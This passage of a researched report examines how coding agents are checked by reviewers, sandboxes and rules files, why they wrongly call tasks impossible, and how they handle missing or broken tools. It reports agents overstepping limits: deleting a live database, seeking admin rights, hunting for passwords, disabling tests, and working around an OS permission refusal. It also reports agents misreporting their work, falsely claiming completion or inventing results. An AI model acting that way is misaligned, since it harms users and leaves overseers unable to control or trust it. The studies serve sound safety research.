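The reviewer seems to have helped more in Codex. The attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and in 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. OpenAI has released a new version of that reviewer since the test.

### Checking what a command does

Reviewers can also fail when a command's text does not show its effect, as with `python script.py`. Another example is `make clean && make`, which usually deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. A project file called the Makefile determines what `clean` deletes, so the same command can remove only the build folder in one project and the source code in another.

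*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the disk. When a command edits or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original alone. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can then go back to an earlier snapshot, but it cannot make changes permanent by itself. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to make them permanent. Because reading a secret cannot be undone, YoloFS asks the user before a command opens files in sensitive places.

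The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in very small projects. Each task asked for something routine, such as running a formatter or a code checker, but the tool that did the job also damaged files. They ran terminal versions of the agents, with Claude Code using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, the agent saw that a code checker had deleted two files, found this unusual for such a tool, and restored them.

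In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The real files were still intact because the changes were waiting for the user's decision. However, no user took part in the experiment, so it does not show whether people would have rejected the changes. A final review has an advantage over a stream of prompts because it comes once and shows changed files instead of commands. The survey finding about diffs suggests that this helps, but it is only an association.

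YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Its success rate was about the same (99% with YoloFS and 98% without). Codex also needed the user 0.4 times per task, because its sandbox lets it work freely inside the project.

A second group, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), repeated the test on a larger scale in *Shall We Approve?*. They extended the YoloFS tasks to 102 dangerous ones and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command and differed only in the code inside the tool. They also built Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network, records the effects, and gives a short report of them to a separate model. If that model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it discards them and tells the agent why.

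| Check on the agent's commands | Dangerous tasks that ended in damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | Not applicable (never blocks a command) |
| Caper's reviewer without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

In the fourth row, a strict reviewer that judged the text alone, without seeing the effects, prevented most of the damage but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report of effects, the same model could tell harmful actions from their harmless twins. For the auto mode row, the researchers ran Claude Code's review procedure with an OpenAI model, so the result does not measure Anthropic's own reviewer exactly. Caper used the same model, though, and damage fell from 62.7% to 6.9% when it replaced the built-in reviewer in Claude Code.

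The YoloFS result is roughly in line with the first study's. About 65% of the dangerous tasks in the YoloFS test ended without damage, and the agent in the first study corrected eight of 11. The YoloFS figure reflects what the agent left behind, before any final review by a user. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in damage. Wu, Chen and colleagues conclude that something other than the agent should judge the changes before they take effect.

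Reversing changes to files also cannot undo a leak, such as when a command sends out a password. In a second set of 682 tasks, which included leaks of private data, 21.2% of runs with YoloFS ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no check. Caper did better, at 6.7%, because it cuts off the network while it tries a command. That result comes from Caper's makers, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew how Caper works.

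### Whether written rules hold

Many projects contain a file of rules for agents, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. Suppose the owner of the web shop writes "Never delete anything in the orders folder" in such a file. The harness adds this rule to the model's prompt, which makes a deletion less likely but still possible. The user's request, the other rules, the contents of files and the model's training also influence the next tool call, and the basic loop doesn't check the finished call against the rule.

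Unlike a written instruction, a deny rule does not depend on the model to follow it. The harness applies the rule to the tool call the model produces, even if the model has lost track of the rule or misinterpreted it.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared the two in an experiment whose hypotheses and analysis he registered beforehand. (Markdown is the plain text format of most rules files.) He ran four command-line agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) on up to 20 small projects under three conditions: no rules file, a 278-word rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length. He turned off all permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone, and checked the results with tests the agents could not read.

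The agents produced none of the kinds of bugs that Dhuri checked for, with or without the rules file, so the file could not reduce them. But it lowered the share of hidden tests that passed from 98.2% to 90.9%. Nearly all of this drop came from Codex, whose pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 points.

Two of the rules conflicted. One required the agent to implement exactly what the task specified. The other required a special key with any request that someone might send twice, so that a repeated payment, for example, would not go through twice. Codex applied the second rule to parts of the program where the task had not specified a key, and the hidden tests failed because they did not send one. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported the task complete and its own tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

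Dhuri accepts that the file's wording supports Codex's interpretation and that the hidden tests reflect his own. Still, three agents given the same text did one thing and a fourth did another, which would not happen with a rule enforced by software.

The second part of the experiment tempted three of the agents to cross a boundary. In one task, the permitted route to some data refused the request, while another route, marked "do not use", would have worked. Other tasks offered a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send out an access token (a kind of password), or an invented software package. The rules file for these tasks included an added rule against the action. For the first three kinds of task, a gate in front of the test service checked requests against a fixed list of forbidden ones. The gate was an ordinary program that made its decisions without using a model.

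Agents attempted the forbidden request in five of 90 runs behind the gate, three with no file and two with the rules file. All five runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked every request. Five attempts are far too few to show whether the rules file had an effect. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, all runs with the rules file or no file took place behind the gate, so the experiment cannot show how often the agents would have succeeded without the gate. Only the runs with the neutral file had no gate, and the forbidden request reached the service in seven of those 45 runs.

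A smaller result suggests that the file did influence behaviour. Without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs of one task type. With the file, which forbade this, OpenCode tried this only once, and the gate blocked it. But on the same tasks, the three agents asked a person before the destructive action less often with the file (eight of 15 runs) than without it (11 of 15). Each combination was run only once and one person scored most of the results, so the study supports only the modest conclusion that the file worked as advice an agent might follow, and the gate stopped whatever was on its list.

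Agents can also lose instructions when the harness shortens a long conversation. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found 56 in which the agent had not followed an explicit instruction. The agent ignored the instruction in 38 of these, and the harness had dropped it from the context in 28 (some reports involved both). A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that was missing from its context.

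An automatic reviewer falls between advice and enforcement. When a user writes "don't push", Claude Code's reviewer can stop a tool call from running, but the reviewer is a second model interpreting the same sentence, with the error rates described above.

A rule can be enforced only if someone can state it in a form that software can check. Dhuri's gate worked because he could list the forbidden requests in advance. Zhong and colleagues found that rules about command text often fail because many different commands have the same effect, so rules about files are more reliable. For the web shop, that means making the orders folder read-only for the agent instead of listing the commands that delete files. Software can't check a rule such as "change no more than I asked for", so the user can only give it to the agent as a written instruction and then look at what the agent changed.

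## Why do agents say a task is impossible and later do it?

Agents also give up on tasks that no rule or sandbox prevents. An agent makes a false impossibility claim when it says something can't be done even though it has the means to do it. The same agent may later do the task, or the user may discover that it was possible all along. Several different faults lead to much the same claim. In the case researchers have measured best, the agent tried one approach, failed, and took the failure as proof that no approach would work.

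### Three reported cases

The best-known example comes from Replit, whose online platform lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application for SaaStr, his community for founders of software companies, when the agent reportedly deleted the application's live database. In a 19 July post reproduced in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

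Other reports make it likely that a way to restore the data existed from the start. The broadcaster NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the platform had backups and could restore a project with one click after an agent's mistake. The news site The Stack quoted a description of the rollback function that lists database changes among what it reverses. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, and Replit gave it access afterwards.

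It is less clear why the agent made the claim. The accounts by SaaStr, The Register and Fortune (2025) do not include the session's transcript, so they do not show whether the agent tried the rollback. Fortune reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A model without access to documentation could produce the same false statement without any intent to mislead, although SaaStr calls the claim deception.

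A Cursor user described a different kind of denial in the forum post *LLM condescending/refusing to realize it has access*. The user wanted the agent to reset someone's password directly in the live database because the application couldn't send emails yet. The user was positive that the agent had made such changes before through AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent, running on GPT-5 Codex, answered, "I haven't actually done that–ever." Another reply was just "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

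Cursor's staff replied that the agent has no direct access to AWS or live databases. They suggested that the agent might earlier have run AWS commands in the terminal or used an MCP server the user had connected that gave access to the database, though they allowed for other explanations. They also suggested starting a new chat in case the model had lost track of the context. The thread contains no record of the earlier session, so it does not establish whether the agent ever changed the database.

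In the third case, the agent already had the tool it needed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, mentions agents that declined to take a screenshot although Playwright, a browser-control tool, was available. This example comes from session logs rather than a user's memory, but a language model labelled the episodes and may have misjudged which tools an agent had.

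### Six causes that look alike

The table sorts the possible causes by what the user is likely to see and what has to change before the task succeeds.

| Cause | What the user sees | What changes before it works |
|---|---|---|
| The harness does not offer the tool in this session | The agent prints commands and asks the user to run them | The user enables the tool or opens a session that has it |
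| A permission rule or the sandbox blocked a call | An error or refusal, then "I don't have access" | The user approves the call or loosens the limit |
| The model declines for policy reasons and words it as inability | "I can't help with that", often with no attempt and no reason | The user explains the purpose, or another model handles the request |
| The training data describes older software or weaker models | A confident general statement before any tool call | The agent reads current documentation or simply tries |
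| The model has no memory of earlier sessions | "I have never done that" | The user shows the agent a record of the earlier work |
| The agent takes one failed route as proof that no route exists | Failed attempts, then an explanation of why the task is impossible | The agent tries a different approach |

When a tool is missing or a call is blocked, an agent may be right to say it can't do a task. If the user then enables the terminal and the agent runs the tests, its earlier statement was still correct. The agent is wrong if it generalises from the session to the product, such as by saying "Cursor can't run commands" when only the current session lacks a terminal tool.

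Users may have little evidence of why an agent doesn't do a task. In an older, undated forum post, *Can cursor composer "agent" run terminal commands?*, a user wanted a list of all files in a folder and its subfolders. The agent kept explaining which commands would produce the list and offered to analyse the output once the user had run them. Two competing agents completed the same tasks. The Run button beside the suggested command did nothing, so the terminal tool may have been missing or broken, but the agent didn't indicate either in its replies.

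Policy refusals are hard to recognise because "can't" can mean either unable or unwilling. The Cursor user suspected a policy refusal, since a request to change another person's password in a live database resembles what an intruder might ask for. The agent replied only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which is consistent with a policy refusal but also with a session that had no access to the database.

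Outdated knowledge particularly affects agents' claims about AI. A model learns what AI systems can do from text written before its training ended, and that text describes its predecessors. Tang and colleagues found that some agents refused to call AI models available to the developer because the agents' knowledge of which models exist was outdated. Replit's rollback function may be a similar case, if the training data hardly covered it.

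When the agent said "I haven't actually done that–ever", it could not have been remembering earlier sessions. A model has no information about earlier sessions unless the harness or the user supplies a record of them, so without one it can't tell whether it did something last week. The user had also selected Cursor's Auto setting, which chooses the model, so a different model may have handled the earlier session. An accurate answer would have been that the current session contained no record of such a change.

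Although agents sometimes call a task impossible and later do it, models in two studies overestimated how often they would succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it, and every model overestimated its success rate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found the same with coding agents. GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35% of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%, and all three had predicted higher rates.

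An agent can be overconfident and still wrongly claim that a task is impossible, and its overconfidence may even contribute to the claim. An agent that overrates its own work tends to assume that it carried out an attempt properly, so when the attempt fails, it looks for the fault in the task.

### An experiment with a robot-programming agent

The most detailed study of this mistake concerns an agent that programs robots rather than ordinary software. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, as it wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. The agent ran each program from several starting positions, read the camera images and the values that the robot's functions returned, and revised the program a limited number of times. A coordinating agent handed out the tasks, and a shared library carried lessons from one task to the next.

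In one task, the robot had to open a drawer and put cream cheese inside. On a related task with the same drawer, the gripper missed the handle and closed on air. The function that closes the gripper correctly reported that it had finished. When the arm pulled back and the drawer stayed shut, the agent concluded that a mechanical stop was blocking it. Because of that conclusion, the coordinator closed the cream cheese task too.

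Sun and colleagues made two changes. First, after each failed run, they gave the agent a log of what its actions had physically done, built from the robot's own readings and from depth images. For a failed grasp, the log might record that the jaws had closed to 4 millimetres with no surface between them and that the nearest surface was 2.6 centimetres further on. The log marked each entry as a measurement or an inference and ended with where each object had come to rest. Second, they tightened the rule for adding a lesson to the shared library. A second agent already had to reproduce the result, and now the program behind the lesson also had to succeed from at least eight of 15 starting positions.

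The researchers then read the final reports on 60 tasks. They counted an impossibility claim when the agent said a required step could not be done, and ignored explanations that cited bad luck, a bug or a lack of time. They called a claim false if any setup they reported reached 80% success on the task. The figures below are averages over two complete runs of each procedure.

| Out of 60 tasks | Original procedure | With both changes |
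|---|---|---|
| Tasks declared impossible | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Tasks falsely declared impossible | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| Tasks left unsolved after a false claim | 14.0 | 4.5 |

Measuring the actions reduced false claims the most. The library rule alone lowered them only from 19.5 to 16. Adding the measured actions lowered them to 11, and adding the objects' final positions lowered them to 8.5. Across the 60 tasks, the share of successful test runs rose from 70.1% to 86.9%.

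Sun and colleagues list eleven of the false claims that a task was impossible, along with the best result on each task. In every case, the same model succeeded in at least 90% of test runs during another pass through the tasks. In six cases, it did so under the original procedure, without the log.

Several of the claims began with a correct measurement. The agent measured that a drawer had moved 1.9 centimetres and inferred a mechanical stop. It measured that a bowl's rim was wider than the open gripper and concluded that the robot could not pick up the bowl. In another task, it measured a bowl although the instruction was about a plate. It based two claims only on its conclusion from a related task.

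A second agent did not reliably catch these errors. After one program failed from all 15 starting positions, the agent proposed a lesson for the library that a narrow, top-heavy bottle cannot be placed in the basket. The checking agent tried to place the bottle, also failed, and approved the lesson. The agent then cited the lesson in the next task, which failed in all 50 test runs. But in the other pass, the bottle task succeeded in 88% of test runs under the original procedure and in all of them with Skeptic. Two agents with the same model and instructions are likely to fail in the same way, so their agreement adds little evidence.

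Sun and colleagues also tested whether more effort would help. They picked seven tasks on which the model had failed in all 350 test runs. In one condition, they removed or rewrote all the impossibility claims in the library and required the agent to try three distinct strategies before declaring a task blocked. The agent succeeded in nine of 350 runs, all on the same task. In another condition, they gave it a library of strategies and code sketches that a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had prepared for these tasks. It succeeded in 342 of 350 runs.

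The model could therefore do the tasks but did not work out how on its own. When it had to try three strategies, it mostly varied its original approach and kept its original explanation of the failure. The 342 successes are an upper limit on what better advice can achieve, because the supplied library contained code for the tasks in the test. Still, the gap suggests that naming a promising approach may help an agent much more than telling it to "try again, another way."

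The same experiment shows that counts of false claims can be too low. Sun and colleagues left two claims that a task was impossible off their list of false claims because the model had not solved those tasks in any of the main runs. With the strategies from Claude Opus 5.5, it solved one of them in 90% of runs and the other in all of them.

An agent can wrongly call a task impossible even when it has measurements. In a task that required turning off a stove, the agent's program succeeded from 12 of 15 starting positions. The log of the three failures recorded a firm grip on the knob and no movement of the stove, but it didn't record the knob's angle. The agent said the knob could not be turned, although its program had just turned it 12 times.

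The study covers one small model in two simulators, with two complete runs of each procedure in the main comparison, so its figure of 19.5 in 60 should not be applied to agents in an editor. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 98.6% of runs under the original procedure on a larger set of 80 tasks, so a stronger model has far fewer failures to misread. The mechanism may well carry over to software, because a command can finish without an error and still not do what the agent wanted. An agent that checks only whether the command finished will then look for the cause of the failure in the wrong place.

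### What a "cannot" asserts

A task is impossible only if every way of doing it fails, including ways nobody has thought of. A single success therefore disproves a claim that a task is impossible, but failed attempts cannot prove it, however many there are.

An agent can show that a task is impossible only by giving a reason that rules out every method available to it. Suppose the administrator owns the web shop's source folder, and the agent's account has read-only access that the agent can't change. Any edit to those files will then fail for the same reason, whichever tool the agent uses. Three failed edits, without such a reason, show only that those three attempts didn't work. An agent may also see correctly that one function doesn't do something, but wrongly conclude that nothing else does.

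Whether an agent can do a task also depends on its tools, permissions and network access. "I can't run the tests" describes only what the agent can do with its current access, so comparing that statement with a later success is fair only if the access was the same both times. The Cursor thread doesn't show what the earlier session had access to, so nobody can make that comparison.

### How often chance alone reverses the verdict

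A model chooses its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can take different routes and end differently. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts at a certain task, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

```
1 - (1 - 0.3)^5  =  1 - 0.7^5  =  1 - 0.168  =  0.83
```

Any single attempt at the task will probably fail, but the agent will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. In 53% of these five-attempt series, the first attempt fails and a later one succeeds. If the agent says the task is impossible after that first failure, the user later sees it succeed with the same tools, permissions and model.

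Repeated failure is still evidence that a task is impossible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the task is impossible, and that otherwise the agent has a 30% chance of succeeding on each attempt. After five failures, the probability that the task is possible falls from 50% to about 14%. This would justify giving up on a minor task, but it is a poor basis for telling someone that their data is gone.

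The calculation's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs in which coding agents tried to resolve issues in software projects, often several times each. It measured how similar the outcomes were across attempts at the same issue, on a scale where 0 means they are no more alike than outcomes for different issues and 1 means they are always the same. The values were between 0.71 and 0.82 across four combinations of model and harness, which means that an agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on most issues.

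This lowers the 83% considerably. If an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts on average across a collection of issues, and success rates vary between issues according to a beta distribution (a common choice for such data), the correlations that Srinivasan and colleagues measured imply that at least one of five attempts at an issue succeeds only about 40% of the time. Chance produces frequent reversals on tasks at the edge of an agent's ability but few on other tasks, where another attempt is likely to help only if something else changes, such as the agent's information or approach.

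Srinivasan and colleagues also tried to predict from the early part of a run whether it would succeed. When they compared attempts at the same issue, their predictions after 20,000 tokens were no better than chance. In 216 of the 224 settings they tested, letting runs continue solved more issues and used fewer tokens than stopping unpromising ones and starting again. An early setback is therefore a weak reason for an agent to give up. However, these were ordinary runs, not ones in which the agent had already settled on a mistaken explanation. In that situation, a new chat at least removes the explanation from the context.

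### When the agent is right to stop

Some tasks are impossible with the means available, and an agent that won't accept this can do harm. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to solvable repair tasks, such as a read-only folder or a missing software package. Six of the twelve kinds of obstacle could be removed only with outside help. Two others were brief faults that cleared on a retry, so an agent that gave up at the first error would fail those tasks.

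For each obstacle, the researchers defined how much evidence an agent needs before it may reasonably stop. A single error was rarely enough. If a package was missing, the agent also had to try to install it and fail. If it could not write to a folder, it also had to either check who owned the folder or try to change the permissions and be refused. These checks come close to justifying the word "cannot" because they show why other attempts will fail too.

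The study covered 19,371 runs by eight models. When the agent needed outside help to get past an obstacle, 98.6% of runs gathered enough evidence to show this, often within a few steps. Yet about a third of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. In one run, an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by the fifth step to conclude that it could not write to the source folder. It then tried to gain administrator rights, looked for protected passwords, and disabled the failing test. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected in the study came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

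No user was pressing these agents. A user who answers a justified "cannot" with "yes you can, just do it" adds to a pressure that already exists, when the remaining options are mostly bad. Pressing an agent is most dangerous when the obstacle is a safeguard, since someone may have made the folder read-only on purpose. It is also risky after data loss. If Lemkin had told the agent to rebuild the database by any means, it might have overwritten something the rollback needed.

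Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a tool that let the agent end the run and send a person a description of the obstacle and the help it needed. The share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. With the tool, the agent also handed off a few tasks too early, when the fault would have cleared. Its descriptions nearly always named the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly covered what the agent had already done and tested.

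Other experiments also find that agents more often continue wrongly than stop wrongly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks from settings such as travel booking and file management. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. Agents also act as if they had tools they lack. When *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removed a tool that a task required, the nine models compared carried on in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases, despite an instruction to stop.

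Models differ in how well they judge which tasks to do and which to decline. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was right on 91.7% of the tasks it should do but only 43.6% of those it should decline. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on tasks it should decline (79.0%) than on those it should do (76.5%). How reliable a "cannot" is therefore depends on the model, which is awkward for users whose editor chooses the model automatically.

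An agent can be right that a task is impossible but say so too late. Liu and colleagues describe a request to cancel a flight and rebook. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Asking an agent to check that the whole task is possible before it takes the first irreversible step guards against this better than persistence afterwards.

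### An agent that found a way

Users also misjudge what agents can do. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes a session with Claude Fable 5 in the command-line version of Claude Code. Willison gave the agent a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar in a web application and told it to look for the cause in the application's dependencies. When he came back a few minutes later, a browser window opened on his screen and went to the dialog box with the scrollbar. He had not told the agent to use a browser, and he was fairly sure that it couldn't click or type in one.

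The agent opened the dialog box without clicking or typing. The box opens when the user presses the slash key, so the agent edited the application's page templates to simulate that key press 1.2 seconds after the page loaded. It took screenshots with a built-in Mac command. To measure the faulty text box, it wrote a small web server, added code to the page that sent the measurements to the server, and read them from a file. Partway through, a safeguard switched the session to Claude Opus, which used the same methods to find and test the fix. The fix was two lines long, and the session would have cost about $12 at list prices.

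This agent needed to do much the same thing as the agents that declined to take a screenshot, and it was also blocked at first. It tried to get a browser window's ID number through the Mac's scripting program, but the operating system blocked the request because that program lacked the necessary permission. The agent then got the number through a Python library. If it had taken the first failure as proof that the task was impossible, it would have reported that it could not capture the window.

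Willison could not have learned from the agent's list of tools that this was possible, because the terminal is a single entry in that list. The agent treated the operating system's refusal as another obstacle to get around, which would be alarming if the refusal had been meant to keep the agent away from the screen. Willison concluded that he needed to lock down his setup.

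## What happens when a tool is missing, disabled or broken?

A coding agent may assume that a tool is available and works, then fail when it tries to use it. This is the opposite of underrating its abilities by wrongly saying it cannot do something. A change of mode may have removed the tool, the tool may fail without an error message, or the user may have asked for a tool that does not exist. Whether the agent notices and tells the user depends largely on what the harness returns and whether the task allows the agent to admit failure.

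### When a change of mode removes a tool

Cursor's Ask mode is meant for questions, so the harness withholds the editing tool. The forum post *Agent doesn’t know it lacks Edit access*, about a version from July 2025, describes a user who asked an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro to make some edits, then switched to Ask mode and asked a question. The model still tried to edit files and often failed to answer.

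The post does not include the prompt or any error messages, but a likely explanation is that the prompt still contained the earlier edits, each with a result showing that it had worked. The main sign of the change was one definition missing from the list of tools. In the rest of the context, requests in this project led to edits, so another edit was a likely next step. If this explanation is right, asking the question in a new chat should avoid the problem.

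When a model calls a tool that is not on its list, the result depends on the harness. The list is text describing which tools the model may request, and the model can still produce a name that is not on it, perhaps one it found earlier in the conversation. The harness then looks up the name and runs the matching function. If it searches only the tools offered in this session, it returns an error, but if it searches every function the program has loaded, it will run even a tool that the user switched off. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (Czapla, 2026) reports a case in which a model called a function outside its list, and the call ran because no software had checked the name.

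Telling the model not to use a tool works most of the time, but not reliably enough to protect files. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) needed to take editing tools away from Claude Code and Codex for an experiment on costs. Claude Code has a setting that removes them, but Codex had none for its editing tool, so the researchers forbade it in the prompt. In the logs they checked, Codex made 344 editing calls with its normal tools and 11 in the two conditions that forbade them, which is few enough for an experiment of this kind.

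### When a broken terminal reports success

When a command finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 means success. In the forum thread *Agent cannot run any CLI commands*, a Cursor user with a version from February 2026 reported that every command the agent ran seemed to succeed instantly. In simplified form, each result looked like this:

```json
{"output": "", "exit_code": 0, "duration_ms": 0}
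```

The agent got this result even for `date`, which always prints something, and for `false`, which only returns a failure code. The user restarted the computer, reinstalled Cursor and opened new chats, but the problem remained.

The user had renamed the project's folder, but the terminal tool still tried to start each command in the old one. It failed before running anything and returned no error. The user found the cause by accident, when the agent tried to write to a file path that contained the old name. Once the user told the agent that the folder no longer existed, its commands worked. Cursor's staff agreed that the tool should have returned a clear error. They thought the editor had probably saved the old path in workspace data that a reinstall leaves in place.

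The fault was easy to miss. Many commands, such as the one that creates a folder, print nothing when they succeed, so an empty result with exit code 0 normally means that the agent can go on to the next step. If `npm test` returned this result in the web shop, the agent might report that the tests had passed, even though a test run normally prints a summary and takes longer than 0 milliseconds. Running `echo hello`, which should print "hello", would expose the fault.

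In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured how much an error message affects a model's honesty. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of an invented bank account, and made the tool fail in eight ways. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model gave a value that the tool's result did not support, or declined and gave a false reason. The figures cover the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer.

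| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error code or a timeout | 0.0% |
| "ok", with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", without the field needed | 14.0% |
| "ok", with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| "ok", with an unreadable value | 23.3% |
| "ok", with "[REDACTED]" as the value | 45.3% |

The model honestly reported every failure the tool announced, but not all of those it had to detect itself. The highest rates of dishonesty partly reflect the scoring, which counted a model as dishonest if it repeated "[REDACTED]" as the account balance, an error a reader would notice at once. The Cursor fault is closest to the case in the "no data" row.

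An instruction requiring the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. An instruction to check the result, without a status for failure, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an approved alternative to answering. However, the tool failed on every question, so the test does not show how often the status instruction would make the model reject a good result.

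A model can also detect that data is missing and still not report it properly. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 wrote reports from an agent's log. In the log, a tool had accepted a broad query but never returned the results, leaving only those of an earlier, narrower query. None of 200 reports said that the answer was not yet available. When the researchers asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, GPT-5.5 identified the gap every time. When they made only a general request for honesty, 98% of reports mentioned the problem as a caveat but still answered from the old data.

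### When a feature name is mistaken for a tool

Some editors let users type shortcuts such as `@web` in the chat. These belong to the editor's interface, and the model may have no tool of that name. *Friction Note*, an undated account from the Agent Ecosystem Testing project, describes the resulting confusion in Cursor and Windsurf, another AI code editor.

In the Cursor tests, the tester wrongly believed that `@Web` made the agent fetch a given web page. The agent ran the tests, wrote reports and listed `@Web` among the tools it had used. The tester learned of the mistake only from an outside review.

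In Windsurf, the prompt told the agent to use `@web` to fetch a particular web address. Windsurf's documentation describes `@web` as a way to force a search, and a separate tool called `read_url_content` fetches addresses. All five models the tester tried correctly used `read_url_content`, but none mentioned departing from the instruction until the tester asked. Their explanations conflicted. SWE-1.6, a model from Windsurf's owner Cognition, said it had no tool called `@web`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described `@web` as a directive for users. GPT-5.3-Codex insisted that it had used `@web`, which it said stood for `read_url_content`.

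Each model had received a message containing `@web`, an address to fetch, and a list of tools. All five chose the correct tool because they could match the task to a tool's description. Their answers suggest that they were mostly guessing about how the editor itself treats `@web`.

The Cursor result shows that an agent can include a name in its list of tools used simply because the user mentioned it. The counts can be wrong too. In another Windsurf test, the model GLM-5.1 reported 13 calls to a reading tool, while the editor's display of its steps showed 19.

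### Do agents stop when a necessary tool is gone?

Cheng and colleagues studied what agents do when, unlike in the Windsurf tests, no remaining tool can do the job. They started with 2,327 tasks from four existing collections, covering areas such as function calls and customer service for shops and airlines, but not work on a software project. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt the tasks, then removed from each task the tools used in every successful run. For example, if all three models had used the same payment tool to complete a purchase, the new version of the task had no payment tool.

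This produced 1,036 tasks that should be infeasible. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, a substitute for the removed tool remained. One task had lost its dictionary but still had an encyclopedia and a search engine.

The researchers instructed each model to judge first whether its tools were sufficient. If they were not, the model had to reply only with "STOP" and what was missing. It was not allowed to answer from memory or use unrelated tools as a workaround. The researchers also accepted equivalent statements, such as that a required tool was unavailable, and counted any other response as a false continuation. The table gives averages over the four collections.

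| Model | Original tasks completed | Infeasible tasks continued |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

Models that were good at the tasks were not always good at recognising impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most original tasks but continued with more than half of the infeasible ones. Customer service tasks were the hardest to judge, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued with 99.1% of them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these tasks need longer chains of dependent steps, which makes a missing tool harder to notice. Larger Qwen models were generally better at recognising infeasible tasks, but the largest Llama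 3.1 model did worse than a smaller one. Runs that continued used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped.

Qwen3.5-122B continued with 57.8% of infeasible tasks when it worked alone, but with only 2.6% or 4.1% when it planned and another model carried out the plan. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of model to carry out the plan, probably because a planner has to work out which tools are needed before anything runs. But the researchers tested these pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that stopped too readily would have scored just as well.

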